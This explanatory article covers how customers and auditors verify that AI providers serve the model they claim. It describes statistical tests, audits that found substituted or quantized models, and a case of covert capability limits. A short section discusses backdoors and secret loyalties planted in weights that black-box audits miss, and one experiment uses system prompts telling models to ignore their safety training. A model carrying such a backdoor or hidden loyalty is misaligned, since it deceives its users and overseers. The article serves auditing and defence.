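# Black-box and fine-grained verification of model calls in deployed AI systems

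## Model calls, the claims made about them, and two ways to verify them

Verifying model calls means checking that an AI model ran in the way its operator claims. Most organisations that build on large language models send text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model for them, and act on the text it returns. A model call is one request together with its response. The verifier is whoever checks the provider's claim, and may be a customer, an outside auditor or the provider's own staff. A call has integrity if the provider carried it out as claimed, with no undisclosed or accidental change, and if nothing altered the output on its way back.

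OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to proprietary models through endpoints, which are network addresses that accept a request and return an answer. They charge by the model named and the amount of text they report having processed. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes an audit method for such services, describes an asymmetry of trust in which the customer can see neither the deployed model nor its execution.

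Verifiers can check claims about model calls in two ways. Black-box verification uses only the inputs sent and the final outputs received. Fine-grained verification checks individual calls, or the intermediate outputs within a system of many calls. It uses evidence beyond the final output, such as the numbers the model computed along the way or a second run of the same call on trusted hardware. What each method can verify depends on what happens inside a call.

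### From prompt to answer

Suppose a customer sends the text "The capital of Australia is". The provider's software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and may precede it with instructions the customer never sees. The software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary.

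The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Layer by layer, the provider's hardware combines these weights with the numbers that represent the tokens, using multiplication and addition. The intermediate results are called activations. The final results are the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. "Canberra" should have a high logit, "Sydney" a lower one, and most of the vocabulary a very low one.

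Software turns the logits into probabilities with a formula that has one adjustable number, the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Three candidates with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to about 87%. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding. Providers can also narrow the candidates before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$.

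At temperatures above zero, the choice of token involves chance. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying calls, describes the method that most modern serving software uses. The software adds a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to each logit $\ell_i$ and picks the token with the largest sum $\ell_i + T g_i$. A verifier who knows the seed knows every $g_i$, and so can work out which token the provider should have picked. After picking a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the answer is complete. Many models also write a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and providers often bill for it without showing it in full.

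Quantization reduces the memory and time these computations take by storing or computing the model's numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. This cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter and shifts the logits slightly. A provider who quantizes without disclosing it is selling a version of the model that is cheaper to run under the same name.

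### Why two honest runs can differ

Verifying a model call by running it again and comparing the answers fails more often than one might expect, because honest runs of the same computation can produce slightly different numbers. This numerical nondeterminism causes failures even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

These differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited count of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, gives an example in which only three digits are kept, so 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer adds 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20 first, the 0.1 is lost in rounding and the total is 0. If it adds 10^20 and −10^20 first, the total is 0.1. The post also lists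 eight numbers whose sum takes 102 different values depending on the order.

The order of the additions changes because the load on the server varies. Providers process requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. One customer's rounding errors therefore depend on how many others are using the service at that moment. A common alternative explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) runs many additions in parallel and some finish sooner than others. He rejects this for ordinary model calls, showing with a thousand repetitions that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. Karvonen and colleagues add differences between chips and software versions as causes of variation. They also note that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the route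 can depend on the other requests in the batch.

Thinking Machines measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All the runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two candidates must have had nearly equal logits there, so that a tiny change was enough to reverse their order. After such a split, the texts continue differently. The most frequent answer appeared only 78 times. A verifier who picked two of these honest runs at random and required an exact match would have raised a false alarm more than 90% of the time.

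Software can remove the variation by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, they increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42, though their developers had not fully optimised the code. The answers stay identical only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay fixed, and Karvonen and colleagues expect real deployments to keep mixing them. Most verifiers therefore need a test that tolerates the variation that occurs even when the claims about a call are true.

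### How a statistical test decides

Such a test starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption the verifier rejects only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Karvonen and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the provider followed a stated specification (the model and its weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed) and that any mismatch is harmless numerical noise. The alternative is that the provider deviated from the specification. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the claimed model, or trusted samples from it, as a reference. The verifier compares the provider's output with this reference token by token, combines the mismatches over many tokens into one score, and flags the batch if the score passes a threshold.

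The verifier sets the threshold using past honest runs. Suppose it scores 1,000 batches from an honest setup and 1,000 from a secretly quantized one, and the threshold flags 10 of the honest batches and 900 of the quantized ones. The false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that the test wrongly flags, is 1%. The power, the share of real deviations that it detects, is 90%. Raising the threshold would lower both the false-positive rate and the power.

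Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deviant case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization with 300 output tokens. Even with a high AUC, the verifier still has to choose a threshold, and more tests produce more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who tests 10,000 honest batches a day will investigate about 100 of them needlessly.

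Passing such a test shows only that the verifier found no deviation of the kinds and sizes the test can detect. Honest noise reduces the test's power. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two different GPU types as honest for one of their models, the range of honest scores widened, and a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became harder to detect.

### Five separate claims

"You got the model you paid for" bundles together several claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

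| Claim | Example of a failure | Black-box verification | Fine-grained verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named model ran | A cheaper model answers some calls | Possible from many calls, given a reference | Possible call by call, given a reference or proof |
| Precision and sampling settings were as stated | 4-bit weights; wrong temperature | Possible where the effect on outputs is large enough | Possible; checking the random draw exactly also needs the seed |
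| No undisclosed prompt, filter or steering changed the answer | A filter weakens answers on one topic | Only if the test prompts set it off and the effect shows | Only if the evidence covers the serving system as well as the weights |
| The bill shows the true number of tokens | Inflated count of hidden reasoning | Visible text can be counted; hidden text only estimated | Possible with evidence about the hidden tokens |
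| Each intermediate output is correct | A wrong date feeds the next step | No; only the final result is in view | Possible where a step has something to check against |

Which model ran is the best-studied of these. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which concerns gateways that pass customers' requests on to models, puts the problem in one equation. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the claimed model and $R$ that of a cheaper one. A gateway that swaps in the cheaper model on a fraction $\epsilon$ of calls serves

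$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

At $\epsilon = 1$ every call goes to the substitute. The paper calls anything between 0 and 1 dilution. The mixture differs from $P$ by $\epsilon(R-P)$, so diverting 5% of calls produces one twentieth of the difference that full substitution would. A strictly black-box auditor, who sees only the returned text, has to detect that difference through statistical tests on outputs. Replaying individual calls does not average the difference away, but the verifier still has to pick a call that the gateway diverted.

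The same paper excludes changes of temperature and reasoning effort from its audit, on the grounds that a gateway billing by the token makes no extra profit from them. That scope is reasonable for detecting fraud but too narrow for a customer who wants the advertised quality, because providers also get settings wrong by mistake.

Prompts, filters and steering are harder to verify because they are added around the model and may act only on certain requests. Steering means adding numbers to the model's activations during a call to push the output in a chosen direction. A black-box test with general questions will pass if the intervention acts only on, say, questions about one politician. Replaying an affected call on a reference would in principle reveal a mismatch, but so would replaying a call that used a legitimate system prompt the verifier had not seen. The specification therefore has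 to list the legitimate additions before anyone can verify that there are no others.

The literature disagrees slightly about whether false billing can be detected from a model's output. *IMMACULATE* holds that a false token count leaves no trace in the output, so standard black-box access can't reveal it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) refers to earlier work that estimates the length of hidden reasoning from the visible response. Such an estimate can expose gross overbilling but is unlikely to reveal an excess of a few per cent, so *IMMACULATE*'s position is stronger for small discrepancies. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* also describes a case that claims about the model and the token count don't cover, in which a provider runs the advertised model and counts every token honestly but interferes with generation so that the answers grow longer. The bill is accurate, but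 the provider is dishonest because it conceals the interference.

The correctness of an intermediate output is a different kind of question from the other four. A provider can run the right model at full precision, add nothing hidden, and bill honestly, and the model can still misread a date in a contract. No proof of correct execution will detect this error, and in a system of many calls, later steps may build on it.

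Access also limits fine-grained verification of the first three claims. Anyone with enough hardware can run a reference copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Only the provider has the weights of a proprietary model, so an outside verifier depends on evidence the provider agrees to produce or on samples from an endpoint the verifier trusts.

### Three cases

The best-documented failure of integrity so far was an accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025:

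- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- On August 25 a misconfiguration on some servers began to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.
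- A code change made the same day exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. An approximate version of top-k sampling then sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

Karvonen and colleagues run the last two together as one bug, but the company's account keeps them apart.

The faults took weeks to find, even though Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token and finishes with an acceptable answer. The compiler fault came and went with unrelated conditions, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that the system tended to send a user back to the same wrong server, so some customers had poor service while others noticed nothing. About 30% of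 the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message. Privacy rules further limited which conversations engineers could inspect. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the episode suggests otherwise. Comparing sampled tokens with a reference would have checked for the dropped-token fault more directly than a benchmark score, because that fault was in the sampling step.

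The same problem affected Kimi K2 across many companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the model's weights, and other firms, which it calls vendors, run their own copies and sell access to them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI states that performance varies between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. The company responded with a public test of tool calling, in which a model decides whether to invoke an outside program and writes the request for it. EvalScope, an evaluation tool that includes an adapted version of the test, sends Moonshot's prompts to a vendor and compares the vendor's decisions to call a tool with those of the official service. The main score is an F1, which penalises both missed and extra calls. Karvonen and colleagues, citing Moonshot's results, report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72%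 similarity to the reference on what they call coarse statistics of tool calling.

Moonshot's own investigation suggests that those figures may have causes other than secret quantization. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which the company published with the later K2.6 model, traces a significant part of the anomalies that users reported to wrong decoding parameters. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before it answers. The company also found subtler differences between the official service and third parties, which it calls widespread. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind the widely used model-serving program vLLM, traces other problems to chat templates and advises users to take copies of Kimi K2 with updated ones. A low score on a black-box test thus shows that an installation behaves differently, but not why.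 Even a faultless vendor will not match the reference on every prompt at a temperature of 1.0, so the score is meaningful only when compared with the one the official service gets when it repeats its own test.

The change to Claude Fable 5 was deliberate. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests for certain topics. Requests about cybersecurity or biology visibly went to a less powerful model. Fable would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but less well. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the original system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, said the safeguards for these requests would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes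 the methods listed in the card: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which adjusts a small set of additional weights.

After a day of protest from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and fewer false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first version involved "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities and that the company has replaced it. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to a fallback. In that case, the response records that the fallback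 was used.

Under Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Claude should help to the best of its ability or be open about falling short. Forethought, a research organisation, notes that Anthropic left this training target as it was and changed the system around the model, so that Fable did the opposite on selected requests. Customers could not have learned this from the model's name or the published target. A random sample of calls would have helped little, since only 0.03% of calls, or about one in 3,300, were affected. Those calls were concentrated among people who build language models, who therefore had reason to test for degraded answers. Most other customers would have found nothing however long they looked. The practice came to light because Anthropic disclosed it. Forethought points out that a company could apply a similar intervention to one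 demographic group or one person and never mention it.

### A correctly executed model and a trustworthy one

Verifying calls can show at most that the claimed model ran as specified. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "integrity" more broadly, to mean that an AI system has no secret or unauthorised modifications from any stage, including training. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave in response to a certain trigger, or a secret loyalty, which makes it serve someone's interests without disclosure. Either becomes part of the weights, so a reference copy contains it too and a replayed call will match perfectly. If hardware signs a statement of which weights it has loaded, that statement will be accurate even though the weights are compromised. Testing the model's behaviour can also miss the problem. According to *AIs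 with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, developers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that black-box audits fail to find. Banerjee and Aarne suggest other defences: secure training infrastructure, records of where the data came from, examination of the weights, and monitoring that assumes the deployed model may be compromised.

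## Testing an endpoint from outside

A verifier who receives only text can still test whether an endpoint behaves like the model its provider names. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples, one from the endpoint and one from a reference, came from the same distribution. Later methods keep that framework but change the prompts, how the answers are scored or where the reference comes from.

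### The procedure

The verifier should choose the prompts, the statistic and the threshold before looking at any answers, because a verifier who chooses them afterwards can make an honest endpoint fail.

1. State the claim exactly. "Llama-3 8B" is too vague to test, because the same weights give different answers at another precision or temperature. A testable claim names the weights, the precision, the sampling settings and the maximum length of an answer. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit copies as honest, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both.
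2. Obtain a reference, either by running the published weights or by sampling from the developer's own endpoint. Answers saved from the same endpoint last month also work, though they reveal only whether something has changed since.
3. Choose prompts that resemble normal use, so that the test covers the behaviour the customer relies on. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
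4. Collect answers from the endpoint and the reference with identical settings.
5. Compute a statistic, a single number that grows as the two sets of answers move apart.
6. Set the threshold by working out how large the statistic gets when the endpoint is honest.
7. Decide. Most tests report a p-value, the probability that an honest endpoint would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The verifier rejects the claim if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, and that level is the test's intended false-positive rate.

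### Shortcuts that miss quantized copies

Customers often try something simpler first, such as asking the model for its name. This can expose a crude swap, but Zhu and colleagues note that it doesn't distinguish between sizes, versions or quantized copies of a model. A hidden system prompt can also dictate the reply.

Benchmark audits usually use greedy decoding, as Gao and colleagues point out, so they check only whether the most probable token is the same at each step. Most customers sample at a higher temperature, where less probable tokens also affect the output. Zhu and colleagues add that raw performance alone cannot expose a covertly substituted model, or a provider who diverts only part of the traffic to another model.

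Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its writing are good at telling unrelated models apart. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites one that picked the right model out of five for 97% of full chat responses. However, a quantized copy has the same style as the original, and Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that classifiers fail to identify it. Classifiers also need many labelled answers for training. A test for quantization has to detect small shifts in how often a model gives each answer, from only a few samples.

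### Model equality testing on six short answers

Gao and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a function $k(y,y')$ that is high when two answers are similar and low when they are not. If $P$ is the distribution of the reference's answers to a prompt and $Q$ that of the endpoint's, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

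The formula adds the average similarity between two reference answers to the average similarity between two endpoint answers. It then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

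$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and the software pads shorter answers with a special token. The test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the result over prompts.

Suppose a verifier asks for the weather in four words, three times from each source, and counts each word as one token.

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| cold and very wet | mild but very wet |
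| cold and very grey | mild but very grey |
| cold and rather wet | mild but rather wet |

The three pairs of reference answers match in 3, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 2.67. The three pairs of endpoint answers have the same average. The nine pairs that take one answer from each column have 10 matches in all, an average of 1.11. The estimated MMD is therefore 2.67 + 2.67 − 2 × 1.11, or about 3.11.

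A permutation test shows whether 3.11 is large. If the claim about the endpoint is true, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and any other division of the six answers into two groups of three was equally likely. The verifier recomputes the statistic for all ten possible divisions. The actual division gives the highest value, and the next highest is 0.89, so the p-value is 1 in 10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three answers a side, so the test can't reject the claim at 5%, even though the two columns look obviously different. With four answers a side, there are 35 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is just under 3%. With hundreds of answers, the software shuffles the labels at random many times instead of listing every division.

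Counting matches by position can miss differences between models. Suppose one model answers "hot dry" half the time and "cold wet" otherwise, while another answers "hot wet" half the time and "cold dry" otherwise. Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero, however many samples the verifier collects. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because their kernel works better on small samples than kernels without it. A kernel that counts only exact matches would detect any difference given enough samples, but long answers rarely repeat, so a small sample usually contains no matches. A kernel that compares every possible substring would also detect any difference given enough samples, but it takes a lot of computation.

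### How much the test detects

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five Mistral and Llama models. They asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, for up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1. The test compared the 32-bit reference version of each model with copies at 4, 8 and 16 bits and with a version that had a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes a provider's text recognisable later. With an average of ten answers per prompt, 250 in total, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker against the 16-bit copies, but this matters little in practice because most customers would accept 16 bits as faithful.

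The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's weights. After one pass through 1,000 examples, power was above 50%, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A verifier therefore does not have to guess which topic a provider has trained on.

Complete swaps were easier still to detect. Among 13 models, the test had 100% power for every pair outside the Llama family. Within the family, power fell to 75% for Llama-3.1 8B against the 70B version. A dishonest provider would find that kind of swap profitable, since the 70B model is nearly nine times as large.

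All these figures assume that the endpoint serves the deviant version on every call. If it diverts only a fraction $\epsilon$, the distance falls faster than $\epsilon$ does, because the MMD is a squared distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q_\epsilon)=\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R),$$

where $R$ is the distribution of the substitute's answers and $Q_\epsilon$ the mixture the customer receives. With 10% of calls diverted, the distance is 1% of what full substitution would produce. Random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the verifier would need about 100 times as many, or 25,000 where 250 had been enough.

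### Ranking one answer against a hundred

Zhu and colleagues designed their test for a provider that mixes models and charges for every call. The test sends each prompt to the endpoint only once, so the same budget covers many more prompts, and it collects 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the model.

The local copy then scores all the answers. At each position, it ranks every token in the vocabulary from most to least probable and records the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the logarithm of the average rank, so an answer gets a high score if many of its tokens are improbable under the claimed model. Of the five scores Zhu and colleagues compared, including the total log-probability of the answer, this one separated models best.

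Next comes the percentile of the endpoint's answer among the reference answers. With $m$ reference scores $s_j$ and an endpoint score $s$, it is

$$r=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\{s>s_j\}+U\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\{s=s_j\}\Big),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's answer scores above 62 of the 100 reference answers and ties with three, its percentile lies somewhere between 0.62 and 0.65.

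One percentile means nothing on its own. Over many prompts, though, an honest endpoint's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, because its answers are draws from the same distribution as the reference's. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the $n$ percentiles, sorted in ascending order, depart from an even spread:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-1/2}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

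Four percentiles of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread perfectly evenly between 0 and 1 and give a statistic of about 0.02. Four of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. These higher percentiles would suggest that the endpoint keeps choosing tokens the claimed model ranks low.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD by giving each 100 calls to the endpoint. They varied the share of diverted calls from none to all and averaged the power over that range. Even an excellent test averages below 1, because no test can detect a diversion of zero.

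| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test is better against 4-bit copies, but the margin is wide only for Gemma. It does no better than chance against 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, where its average power of 0.05 is what a verifier would get by flagging one endpoint in twenty at random.

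Gao and colleagues had found that their test was good at detecting 8-bit copies. Zhu and colleagues may have got a different result because they used other models, 100 calls instead of 250, answers of 30 tokens instead of 50, and a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1. Either way, a customer limited to 100 short calls should not expect to learn whether a provider serves 8-bit weights.

The result also depends on the choice of prompts. On programming tasks, the rank test's average power against the 4-bit Gemma dropped from 0.39 to 0.14, and the MMD's was slightly higher at 0.17. Hidden system prompts were far easier to detect. When Zhu and colleagues added three system prompts that instruct a model to ignore its safety training, average power was between 0.86 and 0.90. However, those instructions affect nearly every answer, unlike an intervention confined to one topic.

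The rank test needs the claimed model's weights to generate reference answers and score tokens, so it works only for open-weight models. Its inventors have not tested it against a provider who knows the full method.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model returns the same few numbers again and again, and these numbers differ from model to model. Bruckner turned this into a test that requires only short answers and no access to the model's weights. A model's fingerprint in this test is how often it gives each answer to a fixed list of trivial questions.

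His list has 40 combinations of task and language: ten tasks, including a random number, a favourite colour, a random city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In July 2026 he sent most of these combinations 30 times each to 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44. In a typical combination, the model's most common answer made up 71% of its replies.

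He compares two fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when two models never give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures, in bits, how unpredictable the answers are. If one model answers heads 90% of the time and another 50%, the divergence for the coin flip is about 0.15. The verifier averages the divergence over all combinations and accepts the provider's claim if the average is below a threshold.

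At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of honest cases and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With only eight combinations, or about 120 calls, each error rate was 10.6%. These rates are good for such a cheap test but too high to support an accusation. If 5 of 100 endpoints served a substitute, a test with 7.3% error rates would flag about 7 of the 95 honest endpoints and 4 or 5 of the dishonest ones, so most of its alarms would be false. The honest cases were also easy, because Bruckner compared two halves of the same collection of a model's answers. A different provider's software and chips can introduce further differences.

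In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use fewer questions and ask them more often. They audit relays, which are resellers that offer many companies' models through one endpoint. Their method, distributional fingerprint auditing, uses two questions in Chinese and three in English, each with a short list of permitted answers. The verifier asks a trusted endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the answer counts. To audit a relay, the verifier then asks it each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

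For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two endpoints' answer counts with the counts expected if both had the same answer frequencies. Suppose the reference chose A 700 times and B 300 times, while the relay chose each 25 times. Together, the two endpoints chose A in 69% of cases, so the relay's expected count for A is about 34.5 out of 50. The differences between actual and expected counts give a chi-squared statistic of 8.9 and a p-value of 0.0028.

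Some questions separate a given pair of models well and others not at all, so averaging the five p-values would bury the good evidence. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test instead:

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number and a p-value of 0.5 into zero. If the other four questions all have p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.014, and the verifier rejects the relay's claim at the 5% level. A plain average of the five p-values would have been about 0.4.

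Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They substituted each model for each of the others and ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 pairs. Evidence against the substitutes was strong for almost all pairs, including those within a family. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, where the average p-value was still about 0.005. They varied the number of requests for four claimed models, and at 250 requests more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. With ten answers per question instead of 50, the figure for GLM-5.3 was 91.5%. Auditing one of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting its reference cost at most 96 cents.

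These results are better than Bruckner's, but Miao and colleagues had an easier task. They tested whether 16 models differ from one another, with each model on a fixed endpoint with known settings. Bruckner compared 165 models and had far fewer answers to each question. Neither paper's headline figures cover partial diversion.

Stored fingerprints can also help identify the substitute and estimate how often the relay uses it. Suppose the claimed model answers "7" to some question 70% of the time, a cheaper model does so 10% of the time, and the relay does so 55% of the time. Sending 25% of calls to the cheaper model would produce exactly this rate, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%. The method searches all candidate models and proportions for the combination that makes the relay's answers most probable. In simulations, the estimates became more precise with more requests. The method assumes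 that the true substitute is among the candidates and that the relay diverts every request with the same probability.

One-word fingerprints suit models that answer directly. Bruckner had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning he could not switch off, because a model that reasons first no longer defaults to its usual number. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. These tests therefore check reasoning models in a mode that many of their customers never use.

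### When the endpoint returns probabilities

Some endpoints return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its leading candidate tokens) along with the text. A log-probability gives a token's probability directly, whereas a text-only test needs many samples to estimate it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, 2026) applies a simple test to the average log-probability of each token, using one output token per request. The test detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and, by Chauvin's account, costs a thousandth as much as existing methods.

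Chauvin's method is meant for continuous monitoring, which checks whether an endpoint has changed since the last measurement, and it looks like the best available choice for that. It is less suited to catching fraud, because the provider computes and reports the log-probabilities, and a dishonest provider could alter them or stop returning them. Many commercial endpoints already return only text.

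### What audits of live services have found

Gao and colleagues ran the first large audit in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints that served one of four Llama models, across nine companies, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The false-positive level was 1%, and an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Auditing the most expensive endpoint cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts.

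All 11 failures came from five companies. Perplexity failed every test on all four models, Amazon Bedrock failed on three models, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, so passing does not show that a provider runs full-precision weights. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

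Some deviations are harder to explain by quantization because they are so large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. In the sample answers that Gao and colleagues print, the reference gives a different made-up publisher or year for a book almost every time, while Perplexity's version repeatedly gives "St. Martin's Press, 1988". Gao and colleagues conclude that its answers vary less than they should. A lower temperature than the one requested would have that effect, though the audit could not establish the cause. Distance was also only a moderate guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy between endpoints.

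Zhu and colleagues later tested a handful of live endpoints for smaller models, repeating each test 500 times. Their rank test rejected Llama-3.2-3B from Nebius in 96% of trials and from Novita in 99%, and the MMD test gave nearly the same figures. For Mistral-7B from Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected every time, but the rank test rejected in only 19% of trials. Hugging Face's service had dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character one place to the left and broke the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. A verifier should therefore check a few raw answers before trusting a 100% rejection rate.

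Bruckner's 2026 survey suggests that differences between providers remain common. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers on OpenRouter served nominally the same model, the fingerprints were further apart than his measure allows for a single model. He also found a company's proprietary flagship whose fingerprint he could not distinguish from that of an open-weight Qwen model. He describes both findings as deviations in behaviour that others can check, and does not allege fraud.

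Unofficial resellers may be worse. Miao and colleagues cite recent measurements that found deceptive claims about models on a meaningful scale among "shadow APIs". A relay has an incentive to deceive because it can charge for an expensive model, serve a cheaper one and keep the difference. None of these surveys sampled the market at random, and the shares of 11 in 31 and 10 in 34 count different things. The surveys justify testing an unfamiliar provider before relying on it, but they do not establish how likely it is to be cheating.

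### Where the view from outside ends

A failed test does not identify the cause. Miao and colleagues say that their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool, a hidden wrapper or some other change to the serving software, and an honest change of settings can also make the test fail. Fingerprint attribution identifies only the best match among the models the verifier included.

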